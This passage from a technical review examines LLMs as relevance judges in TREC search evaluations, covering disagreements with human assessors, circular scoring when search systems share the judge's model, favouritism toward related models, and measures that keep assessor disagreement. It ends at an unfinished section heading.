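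The two years turned out very differently:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau between TREC's ranking of systems and each model's | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 0.62 |
| Assessor gave 0, all five models gave 2 or 3 | 234 pairs (2.5%) | 1,014 pairs (11.4%) |
| Assessor gave 2 or 3, models gave 0 | 11 pairs | 28 pairs |

In 2021, the best system under TREC's labels fell four to six places under the models' labels, and a system in 15th place rose into the top five. The models' labels seemed to favour systems that match words. With Mistral's labels, plain BM25 climbed from 18th to 9th. This pattern would fit the finding that query words sway LLM judges, but Mansour and colleagues call their analysis of it preliminary.

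For 826 pairs, TREC's label and the models' majority label were more than two grades apart, which on this scale means one was 0 and the other 3. Three senior search researchers read TREC's guidelines and independently judged 22 of these pairs, chosen at random. Their alphas with the models' majority label were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.86, about as high as their alphas with each other (0.67 to 0.82). Their alphas with TREC's labels were between −0.77 and −0.55.

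The negative values follow largely from how the researchers chose the pairs. For each pair, the models and the assessor chose labels at opposite ends of the scale, so an expert who agreed with one had to disagree with the other. The list also covers only 4.5% of all the pairs, and the experts judged 22 of them. The result is therefore not evidence about the thousands of milder disagreements, or about how often TREC's assessors were right overall.

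TREC's assessors could also listen to the segment and read the transcript before and after it, while the models had only the segment's text. Mansour and colleagues don't say whether the experts had the audio. If the experts judged the transcript alone, they may have agreed with the models partly because they lacked the same information.

### An independent judge in the support study

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a related task. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o read sentences from generated answers and judged whether the passage cited for each sentence gave full, partial or no support. On the 22 topics where assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two agreed 56% of the time. GPT-4o rated support higher than the assessor did in 30.8% of cases and lower in 13.2%.

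An independent judge re-assessed 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors from scratch. The disagreements came from 22 topics where the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's labels and 14 where they had. On the 22 topics, the judge matched GPT-4o in 51% of cases (kappa 0.29) and the assessor in 31% (kappa −0.03). On the other 14, the judge matched GPT-4o in 52% of cases and the assessor in 37%.

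Thakur and colleagues found clear mistakes by both the human assessors and GPT-4o. Some assessors overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, and others apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o treated police and security specialists as the same, and it sometimes ignored the end of a sentence.

The three also had different standards. In the disputed cases, NIST's assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the independent judge chose "full support" half the time. A judge who often gives full credit will tend to side with the higher label, which was usually GPT-4o's. The judge still agreed with neither side in 18% of the cases from the first 22 topics. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the judge did, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.46. It also chose "partial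 support" about half the time, so the two models may share a standard, and their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right.

### Mistakes or minority opinions

Both studies' results could mean that the original assessors made mistakes and the models caught them, or that the models were closer to what most people think. Assessors do make mistakes, as Sakai and colleagues found when they reversed 46.8% of the rejections they reconsidered. But experts can also side with the model when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose seven in ten people would call a podcast segment relevant, and the model always gives that majority answer. Three times in ten, the assessor will be in the minority and the segment will be disputed. Each new expert will then have a 70% chance of agreeing with the model.

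The podcast results look more like mistakes, or unusually strict assessors, than evenly divided opinion. Two experts drawn from a population split seven to three would give the same answer only 58% of the time, and these experts agreed much more often. The models and prompt were the same in both years, so the jump from 2.5% to 11.4% must come from the 2021 topics or assessors. The support study fits divided opinion better, since its independent judge often disagreed with everyone.

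Neither study asked the original assessors to look again, which would have helped to separate mistakes from considered opinions. Both re-judged only the labels on which the assessor and the model disagreed. Where the two agreed, nobody checked whether other people would have graded the document differently, so any minority opinion that neither held went undetected.

Comparisons that count matches with a single assessor have a similar limitation. Faggioli and colleagues noted that when human labels are the gold standard, researchers can't detect a model that judges better than the people who made the labels, because each of its corrections counts as an error. A reasonable minority answer also counts as an error. Having several people grade a random sample of documents, including those on which the model and the first assessor agreed, would help with both problems.

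## Circular evaluation when judge and search system share a model

Many search systems now contain the same kind of model as the LLM judge, although comparisons with human labels treat judge and system as separate. A system that contains its own judge can get a near-perfect score whatever people think of its results. Researchers call this problem circularity.

### One prediction used twice

A search system predicts how relevant each document is and ranks the documents by that prediction. Soboroff argues that assessors also make predictions, because they say whether they would use a document in a report that they never write. Evaluators compare the two sets of predictions and treat one as the truth. They could just as well score the assessor against the system.

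It takes little work to turn an LLM judge into a ranker. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, describe the procedure: the model grades the top passages in a list of results, and the system sorts them by grade, keeping the original order among equal grades. Suppose a system returns four passages. The LLM judge grades them 0, 3, 1 and 2, in that order, and a human assessor grades them 0, 1, 3 and 2. Sorting by the judge's grades puts the second passage first, followed by the fourth, the third and the first. If no other passage is relevant, nDCG changes as follows:

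| Grades used for scoring | Original order | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessor's | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| LLM judge's | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The score under the human grades improves because the judge's grades contain real information about relevance. The score under the judge's own grades would reach 1 by construction even if those grades were nonsense, though in practice it may fall slightly short because re-ranking can't add a good passage that the system never retrieved.

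Dietz and colleagues compare this to evaluating BM25, the standard word-matching method, against its own rankings. If researchers declared BM25's first ten documents for each query to be the relevant ones, BM25 would have perfect precision in its top ten. That score would not be evidence that BM25 works. GPT-4o's grades are much better estimates of relevance than BM25's scores, but using them both to rank documents and to evaluate the ranking is circular in the same way.

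### Clarke and Dietz's re-analysis of TREC 2024

Clarke and Dietz responded to the claim that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones in TREC's 2024 RAG track. When they removed the 15 weakest of 75 runs, which any judge can tell apart from the rest, tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings dropped from 0.89 to 0.84. Among the 20 best runs by human labels, it was 0.51. UMBRELA's top run came fifth under human labels, and the top run under human labels came sixth under UMBRELA.

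Some of this drop is unrelated to LLMs. The best runs score similarly, and people had judged only 27 topics, so two human assessors would probably also disagree more about the top 20 runs than about the full set. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the differences, but they argue that anyone who wants to stop using human labels needs better evidence about the top of the ranking, since researchers usually reuse a test collection to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

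They also entered their own run in the track, uwc1, which they had built to exploit automatic judging. It took the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt from Faggioli and colleagues' 2023 paper. An LLM then compared the top-graded passages in pairs. The run ordered passages first by these comparisons, then by grade, then by how highly the preliminary runs had ranked them. It came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human labels.

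The team's system ran on GPT-4o, as UMBRELA did, but didn't use UMBRELA's prompt, so a system can benefit without containing an exact copy of the judge. But uwc1 is a single run. In another of the team's runs, uwc2, re-ranking the track's baseline run with an LLM prompt moved it from 7th to 3rd place under UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th under human labels. Putting an LLM judge inside a search system can therefore be a real improvement, and an automatic score alone isn't enough to distinguish a run like uwc2 from one like uwc1.

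### What happens if every system uses the judge

Few of the runs submitted in 2024 used an LLM judge. To see what would happen if they all did, Clarke and Dietz re-ranked every run by the UMBRELA grades that the organisers had used for scoring. Any team could have done much the same, because UMBRELA is public and TREC generally allows any automatic method.

Re-ranking consistently raised the runs' scores under human labels, but UMBRELA's ranking of the re-ranked runs matched the human ranking much less well. The table gives tau between the two rankings. Clarke and Dietz report no values for the top 10 and top 5 before re-ranking.

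| Runs compared | As submitted | Re-ranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve runs had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA, which would normally mean almost no room for improvement. Under human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

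The inflated scores are the stronger of these two results. Tau would probably have fallen somewhat even with an independent judge, because re-ranking makes the runs more alike. Re-ranked runs all sort by the same grades and differ mainly in which passages they retrieved, so their human scores are closer together and harder to rank. Among the top 20, tau was already low before re-ranking and fell by only 0.07. The value for the top 5 is based on ten pairs of runs, seven of them in opposite orders, and ten pairs are too few to mean much. Scoring the re-ranked runs with a second human assessor or an unrelated LLM would have been a useful control.

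That control wouldn't explain a score of 0.95 for runs that people score at about 0.70. Other people's orderings also score below 1 under one assessor's labels, but there the disagreement lowers the score. A system that sorts by UMBRELA's grades loses nothing under those same grades for the passages on which UMBRELA and people differ.

The simulation is deliberately extreme, but milder forms of the same circularity can arise by accident. A team might train its ranker on labels from an LLM, or choose between two designs by their UMBRELA scores. Clarke and Dietz expect automatic and human rankings to agree less as teams do this. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A high tau on the 2024 runs is therefore limited evidence that the rankings will agree in later years.

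### Whether LLM judges favour LLM rankers

A judge might also favour systems that use a different LLM from its own. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a Google DeepMind study, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested this on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. Seven LLM rankers re-ordered BM25's top 100 passages for each query. The researchers also made six "oracle" rankings from NIST's grades. One sorted the passages by grade, and the other five contained deliberate errors, such as swapping the first and last passages. Gemini models then graded the passages with UMBRELA's prompt at temperature 0. The table shows nDCG@10 for some of the 2019 rankings.

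| Ranking | NIST's labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.689 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a model trained to rank | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Oracle, first and last swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Oracle, perfect | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.864 |

With NIST's labels, the perfect oracle scored 0.145 higher than the best LLM ranker. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, it scored 0.083 lower than that ranker, and it scored below all seven LLM rankers in both years. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

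The perfect oracle is itself circular, so the comparison is less clear than it looks. The oracle sorts passages by the grades of NIST's assessors, just as Clarke and Dietz's re-ranked runs sort them by UMBRELA's, so anyone other than those assessors would probably score it lower. BM25 contains no language model, so a judge with a general preference for LLM rankers should exaggerate their lead over it. But the best LLM ranker led BM25 by 0.235 under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, slightly less than its lead of 0.241 under NIST's. The LLM rankers' scores were close to 1, which may have hidden some of the effect. Still, the figures mainly show that LLM judges and LLM rankers agree with each other where NIST's assessors judged differently.

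There is better evidence that a judge favours models from its own family. On the 2020 queries, when both models ranked by comparing pairs, Google's FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash under NIST's labels (0.718 to 0.699), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher (0.933 to 0.917), and the difference was significant. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4, which gave higher scores than human judges did and favoured systems and queries that resembled its own output.

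Balog and colleagues also used the oracles to test whether LLM judges can detect small differences. The six oracles differed by as little as 0.005, but every difference was significant under NIST's labels. On the 2019 data, the three larger Gemini judges ranked the oracles with a tau of 0.60, putting 3 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. On the 2020 data, tau was 0.87, with one pair in the wrong order. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, RankT5 and a weaker ranker also did not differ significantly on the 2019 data, although human labels separated them clearly (0.731 to 0.673). Someone testing a minor change to a search engine needs to detect differences of this size.

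The preference doesn't seem to come from the style of the text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite passages from a balanced sample of 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the rewritten passages slightly lower, if anything. They tested only this pairing of writer and judge. Valence did find such a preference, but in whole coaching conversations.

### Rankers used as judges

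If judging and ranking are the same task, an existing ranker should make a decent judge. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight re-rankers from three families (monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1), ranging from 220 million to 32 billion parameters. A re-ranker gives each passage a score, which they turned into a yes-or-no label by choosing a cutoff. With monoT5 and Rank1, they could also use the "true" or "false" that the model generates.

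They tested the re-rankers on the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2023 and report that these matched or beat UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of cases. That figure fits their tables only if a case counts whenever at least one re-ranker does as well as UMBRELA. Most individual re-rankers agreed with NIST's assessors less often than UMBRELA did, but the Rank1 models came close. In 2022, the 7-billion-parameter version had a kappa of 0.425, compared with UMBRELA's 0.421. Since these models were not built to be judges, this is fairly good support for Soboroff's view that re-ranking and judging relevance are the same task.

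Meng and colleagues then had each judge score nine systems: BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. Each judge tended to score its own re-ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge ranked itself first and the 13-billion-parameter version second, while the larger judge reversed that order. As in the BM25 example, a re-ranker that sorts passages by score will always place those above its own cutoff first.

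Favouritism between families is more worrying, because it doesn't follow automatically from using the same model as judge and search system. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges each rated the other's family second best, and both rated Rank1 much lower, sometimes barely above BM25. Unlike the other two, Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. All three families were trained on the same collection of search queries, so training data alone doesn't explain the split. Choosing a judge from a different family evidently doesn't guarantee neutrality.

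Meng and colleagues think the official human labels probably underrate Rank1, because unjudged passages count as not relevant. For 2019, NIST's assessors had judged about 96% of the passages in RankLLaMA-7B's top ten, but only 85% of those in Rank1-7B's.

### Soboroff's ceiling argument

Circularity concerns systems that resemble the judge. Soboroff makes a further argument about systems that are better than it:

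1. The labels define the best possible ranking, which puts every document labelled relevant ahead of all the others. No ranking can score higher.
2. A system that recognises relevance better than the judge will sometimes depart from the labels, for example by ranking highly a relevant document that the judge rejected.
3. The measure counts each of these departures as an error.
4. The better system therefore scores lower than a system that simply reproduces the judge's labels.

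Suppose documents A, B and C are relevant and D is not, but the judge accepts A, B and D and rejects C. A ranker built on the judge returns A, B, D, C and gets an nDCG of 1. A better ranker returns A, B, C, D and gets 0.97. With correct labels, the scores would be swapped.

Soboroff had seen a case of this in 2001, when he and two colleagues scored TREC's runs against documents drawn at random from the pools and the best systems looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell argued in 2003 that the random labels favoured systems that returned the same documents as many others, whereas the best systems succeed partly by finding what others miss. An LLM's labels are far better than random ones, but they could penalise an unusual system in the same way.

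The argument is valid, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Soboroff sometimes draws. He predicts that the next model will measure as worse than the old one that made the labels, which follows if the old model also competes as a ranker. It doesn't follow that the new model will score below other systems, since they make their own errors and may score far below the maximum. An imperfect judge's labels can still be used to measure progress among systems well below the judge's level. Comparisons become less reliable when systems approach that level or contain the judge, as the best current systems are most likely to do.

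One reply is that the judge may have information that the systems it scores lack. Soboroff accepts that a model fine-tuned on human labels for the test queries can measure systems without those labels, as could a classifier that he and others trained on human judgments in 2007. LARA's human judgments and the known correct file in Canva's test provide the same advantage. But a prompt that contains only the query and the passage gives the judge no information that the search system lacks.

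The judge may also use more computation, since a live search engine has to answer within a fraction of a second, while a judge can spend much longer on a small pool of documents. Training a fast ranker to imitate a slow judge is then real progress, at least until the ranker matches the judge. Soboroff replies that the high cost of LLMs is an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will probably solve. In research evaluations, this difference in computation may not exist. TREC's teams can run large models for as long as they like, and uwc1 used more computation on its best passages than UMBRELA did, because it compared them in pairs after grading them.

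Another reply is that human labels set a ceiling too. Soboroff agrees, saying his proof applies to any answer key, and he regards claims of "super-human" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error. A ceiling is therefore no reason in itself to prefer human assessors. An LLM's ceiling may even be higher than that of crowd workers, since GPT-4 agreed with Bing's searchers more often than crowd workers did.

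The human and GPT-4o ceilings still differ in two ways. First, Clarke and Dietz point out that search engines exist to serve people, so a system that falls short of human judgment has missed its goal, while one that falls short of GPT-4o may not have. Second, a team can use GPT-4o itself as the last stage of its system, but can only imitate a NIST assessor by learning the assessor's habits from published labels. Parry and colleagues suspect some teams have done this, but it is slower and less exact. The ceiling argument is therefore strongest in combination with circularity, when the systems under test can reproduce the judge.

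### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to keep the judge's model out of the search systems. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one LLM or family of LLMs for evaluation. Organisers would then have to forbid teams to use that model, which may be one of the best available, or accept a judge that no team wants to use in its system. Separation may still not be enough, because different LLMs learn from overlapping text, but there is some evidence that it helps. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) found that its automatic method for evaluating generated reports resisted a system designed to exploit circular judging when the models came from different families (Claude and Llama) and the evaluation was tied closely to source documents.

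Using several judges makes it harder for a system to satisfy all of them by imitating one. Dietz and colleagues propose a majority vote that leaves out any judge related to the system under test. This costs more and gives different systems different panels. Balog and colleagues instead recommend using exactly the same judges for every system in a comparison, because otherwise one system may get a more lenient panel than another. An organiser can't fully follow both recommendations unless no judge is related to any of the systems.

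Organisers can also keep the judge's model and prompt secret until teams have submitted their runs. Other researchers then can't check or repeat the evaluation until the details are released, and after that anyone who reuses the collection will know them. Secrecy also gives limited protection, since uwc1 rose to 5th place with a different prompt from the judge's.

Another option is to have people write a secret answer key and use the LLM only to check systems against it. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insider Knowledge* on 19 requests for long reports from a TREC track. For each request, assessors had read the source documents and written 10 to 20 questions with answers, called nuggets, that a good report should cover. An LLM then checked each report for these nuggets. The researchers built Crucible, a system that guesses likely nuggets and writes sentences to answer them.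 For a request about lawsuits against the chemical company Bayer, it correctly guessed that the assessors had asked how much a court ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff.

To test how much inside knowledge could help, they gave one version of Crucible the judge's prompts, so that it could discard sentences the judge would reject, and another the assessors' actual nuggets, as if it had guessed them all. They report that this knowledge made near-perfect scores possible. No real system would guess every nugget, so this is an upper limit. But the risk grows if an LLM drafts the nuggets and people only edit them, because a similar LLM inside a search system may draft much the same list.

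These measures reduce the problem but don't show how much of it remains. Measuring that requires comparing the automatic scores with fresh human labels on current systems. Dietz and colleagues propose doing this every year in a shared competition, in which teams would submit search systems, LLM judges and documents altered to mislead both. The best judge would be used until the next round. Organisers could also repeat Clarke and Dietz's simulation, re-ranking the submitted runs with each candidate judge to see whether its scores rise more than those based on human labels.

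Both proposals need people to judge new topics regularly, which is the expense that LLM judges were meant to avoid. Having people only approve the LLM's labels would be cheaper, but they may accept wrong labels because they trust the LLM or are tired. Dietz and colleagues suggest planting false labels to check that assessors are paying attention, which adds work. Balog and colleagues favour a cheaper compromise, in which the LLM judge picks out promising systems and people evaluate only those. This saves most of the labour, but people will never evaluate a good system that the LLM judge wrongly marks down.

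## The argument that one model removes variety of judgment

Circularity mainly helps systems built on the judge's own model or a similar one. A single model could also distort comparisons between systems that have nothing to do with it, because it replaces many people's standards with one. Dietz and colleagues call this "loss of variety of opinion". They give it only a few sentences, but the full argument has roughly these steps:

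1. Two competent people can read the same query and passage, make no mistake, and give different grades.
2. A human-judged collection divides its queries among several people. One person's preferences affect only that person's queries, and opposite preferences partly cancel in the average.
3. An LLM judge applies one model and one prompt to every query, so any preference it has can run through the whole collection.
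4. Systems that suit this preference score higher than they would with a panel of people, and adding queries doesn't correct the error.
5. Teams keep the changes that raise their scores, so search results gradually move toward what the model prefers.

Faggioli and colleagues give an example of such a preference. A model might tend to accept scientific documents and mark down informal writing. A system that returned many forum posts would then lose marks on every query, whereas in a human panel only the assessors who shared this preference would mark it down.

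Dietz and colleagues expect LLM judges to favour dominant perspectives and penalise unusual but valid results, which would be a further limit besides the ceiling Soboroff describes. The studies they cite in support are about cultural competence and writing with language models, so they are only indirect evidence about relevance labels.

The first step is well supported, but some of the variation in human labels comes from mistakes. *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, analysed 1,304 web pages from a 2010 TREC track, each with five crowd labels on a three-grade scale. All five workers agreed on only 57 pages. The average variance of a page's labels was 0.448, not far below the 0.533 expected from random labelling. The labels carried some information, as their average rose from 0.73 on pages that NIST had graded 0 to 1.13 on pages it had graded 2. But a judge that reproduced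 this spread would probably reproduce a lot of careless work along with any real differences of opinion.

The third step is less certain. A model that takes "axon terminals" to be about finance makes an error on one query, and such errors can average out, as a person's do. Only preferences that recur across queries cause the problem. Earlier experiments found some, including a tendency to agree with LLM rankers and, in many models, a bias toward passages that repeat the query's words. There is much less evidence of recurring cultural or stylistic preferences in relevance labels.

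### Four things a judge could reproduce

A claim that a model does or doesn't reproduce human disagreement can mean several things. Suppose ten people judge two passages for the same query. All ten accept passage A, but six accept passage B and four reject it.

| What the judge might reproduce | What it would have to get right here | What this is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| The modal label | Both passages are relevant | Ranking systems by what most people want |
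| Which documents divide people | B is more contested than A | Choosing which labels people should check |
| The label distribution | A splits 10 to 0 and B splits 6 to 4 | Estimating how many searchers a result would satisfy |
| Which kinds of assessor hold which view | The four who reject B are, for example, specialists who wanted more detail | Checking whether a search engine serves a particular group |

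A judge can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might correctly treat B as more contested than A but put the split at 9 to 1 instead of 6 to 4. Or it might get the split right but attribute the rejections to beginners when they came from specialists. At best, UMBRELA's single grades convey the most common label.

Telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person is one way to aim for the last row of the table. Dietz and colleagues mention these persona prompts as a possible remedy, but they cite early evidence that the prompts have limits and want researchers to measure the loss of variety before relying on them. They think measuring this loss requires independent judgments from people with diverse social and cultural backgrounds.

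### A judge with no variation can pass the usual test

Researchers often test whether a model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. Passage B shows why a good result on this test is weak evidence that the model preserves variety of judgment.

Suppose the model always gives the majority label, so it accepts passage B. It then matches six of the ten assessors, or 60%. Of the 45 possible pairs of assessors, 15 agree to accept the passage and 6 agree to reject it, so two assessors match in 21 pairs, or 46.7%. The model therefore agrees with assessors more often than they agree with each other, even though it gives the passage the same label every time.

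This is an illustration with made-up numbers. It assumes yes-or-no labels, an equal chance of picking each assessor, and a model that always knows the majority view. Part of the gap also comes from the small size of the group. In a large population with the same split, two people would match $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$ = 52% of the time. The model would still be ahead, and it would be for almost any split. If a share $p$ of people hold the majority view, the model's lead over a second person is

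$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (2p-1)(1-p)$$

The lead is zero when people are evenly divided or unanimous. It is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when three quarters of them agree.

As with Bing's searcher feedback, always giving the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen person more often than answering at random in proportion to the population's split, which would match only 52% of the time.

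Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. If people split 6 to 4 in favour of relevance on half the passages in a large pool, and 6 to 4 against on the other half, kappa would be 0.20 between a person and a model that always gives the majority label, but 0.04 between two people.

On TREC-Robust, Bing's best prompts agreed with TREC's assessors about as well as other people had in earlier studies. This suggests that the model predicts common opinion well, but the result is equally consistent with a model whose judgments vary as people's do and one that always gives the most common answer.

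### How a panel averages out individual bias

Test collections depend on the assumption that the relevance judgments represent the people who will use the search engine. Soboroff lists this assumption among the foundations of the method. A TREC track typically has six assessors, who are a small sample of those people, but six opinions can still average out some of each person's bias.

Suppose researchers want to compare systems X and Y. Each assessor has a personal bias that shifts the measured difference between the two systems' average nDCG toward X or toward Y. Across assessors these biases average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.06. If the six assessors judge equal numbers of queries and their biases are independent, the standard deviation of the panel's average bias is

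$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.024$$

A single model whose bias comes from the same distribution keeps the full 0.06. The table shows how often each arrangement would put Y ahead if X is really better by 0.03 and the biases follow a normal distribution.

| Who judges | Standard deviation of the bias | Chance of picking the wrong system |
|---|---|---|
| One model, or one person | 0.060 | 31% |
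| Six people with independent biases | 0.024 | 11% |
| Six people whose biases have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.046 | 26% |

Again, the numbers are only an illustration, and they ignore chance variation from the organisers' choice of queries. More queries would reduce that variation but not the biases in the table. Only more assessors, or assessors who differ more from each other, would reduce those biases.

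The last row matters because real assessors aren't fully independent. NIST's contractors receive the same training and may share habits, as the academics in Parry and colleagues' study evidently did, so a real panel probably averages out less bias than a fully independent one would.

The most disputable assumption is that the model is as biased as a typical person. A model has learned from text by many people, so its standard might be closer to the average than any one assessor's. If its bias had a standard deviation of 0.024 or less, it would be at least as good as the independent panel. The model could also be worse than a typical person if it had a strong preference that few people share. Using several models would help only if their biases differed, and Faggioli and colleagues doubted that they would.

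### Where the replies to the argument hold

TREC normally keeps one person's label for each document, so human judging already discards disagreement about a single document, and a model can't remove variety that was never recorded. Across many queries, however, human labels together can reflect disagreement even though no single label records it. Suppose system X returns a passage like B for each of 50 queries, and system Y returns a passage like A. If a different, randomly chosen person judges each query, about 30 of X's passages will be labelled relevant, compared with all 50 of Y's, which shows that fewer people want X's results. A model that always gives the majority label would label all 100 passages relevant and score the systems equally. With six human assessors instead of 50, the estimate from human labels would be rougher but still right on average.

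Another reply is that system rankings stay largely the same when the assessors change, as Voorhees found. But she built her label sets by choosing one of three assessors separately for each topic, so nearly every set mixed several people's standards. A single model doesn't provide that mixture. Faggioli and colleagues accept that disagreement usually doesn't affect an evaluation unless its causes are systematic. They want researchers to check whether models' labels differ systematically from people's.

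UMBRELA's tau of 0.89 in TREC's 2024 trial shows that rankings can also be robust when one model does all the judging. The reply holds for sorting a wide range of systems into good and bad. It is weaker for the best few systems and for those that resemble the judge. It also doesn't show that variety of judgment is preserved. Dietz and colleagues cite a 2020 study of dialogue systems in which automatic scores ranked the systems exactly as people did, although their correlation with individual human ratings ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure.

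A third reply, that a judge who is equally strict with everyone puts no system at a disadvantage, is true if the systems return similar proportions of borderline documents. Suppose X's first ten results include five clearly relevant documents and two borderline ones, while Y's include four of each. A lenient judge counts 7 for X and 8 for Y. A strict judge counts 5 and 4, so Y loses its lead even though the judge treated both systems alike. A panel with both kinds of assessor would give the systems similar scores, which fairly reflects the assessors' disagreement.

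People also differ in how much more they value a better document. For another part of the thesis, Maddalena and colleagues collected over 50,000 crowd judgments on 18 TREC topics. Workers could give the first document any number, then had to score the others in proportion, so that a document twice as relevant got twice the number. The median scores were close to the simple gains that nDCG often uses, but at least half of the workers chose values that didn't fit the usual gains. The ranking of systems also differed depending on whether the judgments came from workers who used a wide or a narrow range of numbers. Workers followed the proportional rule strictly in only about half of the batches, so some of this variation comes from people misusing an unfamiliar scale. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that any one scale is neutral.

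Faggioli and colleagues also present a case for uniformity. A model doesn't get bored or tired, and it probably judges similar documents alike. This is an advantage where human variation comes from mistakes or a drifting threshold for relevance. In their own trial on the 2021 Deep Learning track, though, fewer pairs of runs differed significantly in nDCG@10 under GPT-3.5's labels (69%) than under the human assessors' labels (74%). Otero and colleagues later found the opposite with GPT-4, so greater consistency doesn't have a predictable effect on how well a judge's labels distinguish systems.

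### Measures that use several labels per document

Before LLM judges existed, several researchers had proposed ways to include disagreement in a system's score. Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, objected that earlier work treated differences between assessors and users as mistakes. They considered such differences natural and set a document's gain to the probability that a random user would find it relevant:

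$$p_{R|i} = P(\text{a random user finds the document relevant} \mid \text{an assessor gave it grade } i)$$

Researchers can estimate this from a sample of documents that two assessors have judged independently. They choose a cutoff for what satisfies a user, such as a grade of 2, and calculate how likely a second assessor is to give at least that grade when the first gave grade $i$. Suppose the probabilities for grades 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05. Researchers then use these as the gains for the whole collection, including documents that only one person judged. Even a document graded 0 gets a gain of 0.05, because one user in twenty would want it. This smoothing also makes scores more stable when only the top grade counts as relevant and few documents have it.

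The method depends on assessors being able to judge as users would. It also uses the average disagreement for each grade, so a passage that everyone would grade 2 gets the same gain as a passage graded 2 on which people would disagree. An LLM could replace the first assessor if people supplied the second labels for the sample. If the same model supplied both labels at temperature 0, the labels would almost always match, and every gain would be close to 0 or 1.

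Other measures use the labels of each document separately. Sakai, in *Unanimity-Aware Gain for Highly Subjective Assessments* (2017), adds up the ratings from $N$ assessors and gives a bonus for agreement:

$$\text{gain} = \text{sum of ratings} + pN(D_{max} - D)$$

Here $D_{max}$ is the top of the rating scale, $D$ is the difference between the document's highest and lowest ratings, and $p$ sets the size of the bonus. A document that everyone rates 0 gets no bonus. Sakai compares this formula with an earlier idea from Li and Yoshikawa, which multiplies the sum by $1 - D/D_{max}$. The table uses five assessors, a scale from 0 to 3, and $p = 0.2$.

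| Ratings | Sum | Li and Yoshikawa's weighting | Sakai's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Li and Yoshikawa's weighting lets one dissenter make a document worthless even when the other four assessors rated it 2 or 3, which Sakai considers unreasonable. His own bonus also depends only on the two most extreme ratings, so one careless assessor can remove it.

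Sakai tested the bonus on 44 runs from a task in which systems find suitable replies to social media posts. The ranking hardly changed from the one based on plain sums (tau of at least 0.98). In some settings, up to three of 120 comparisons between teams gained or lost statistical significance. He had to simulate the individual ratings at random, which probably understates the effect because real assessors agree more often.

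These formulas keep disagreement in the data but favour documents that cause little of it. A search team worried about unusual results losing out would want to favour documents that cause more disagreement, or at least to give no bonus for agreement. In *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation*, Maddalena, Roitero and colleagues (2017) also question treating agreement among crowd workers as a sign of quality, which they say nobody had systematically verified. They propose a measure that retains all of a document's labels. Sakai describes it as replacing a document's single gain with a range or distribution of gains, which makes the system's score a range or distribution too. Readers can then see whether one system beats another for nearly all assessors or only some.

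All of these measures need labels from several people, and repeated labels from one model cannot replace them. If a model at temperature 0 gave a passage a grade of 1 five times, Sakai's formula would raise the passage's gain from 5 to 8 because the labels agree, even if people disagreed about it.

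## Tests of whether relevance judges vary as people do

Most comparisons of LLM judges with human labels have only one assessor's grade per document, so they can't show whether the judges vary as people do. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer by comparing models with each other, with groups of people, or with one assessor whose habits the model could have learned.

### Agreement among models and among experts

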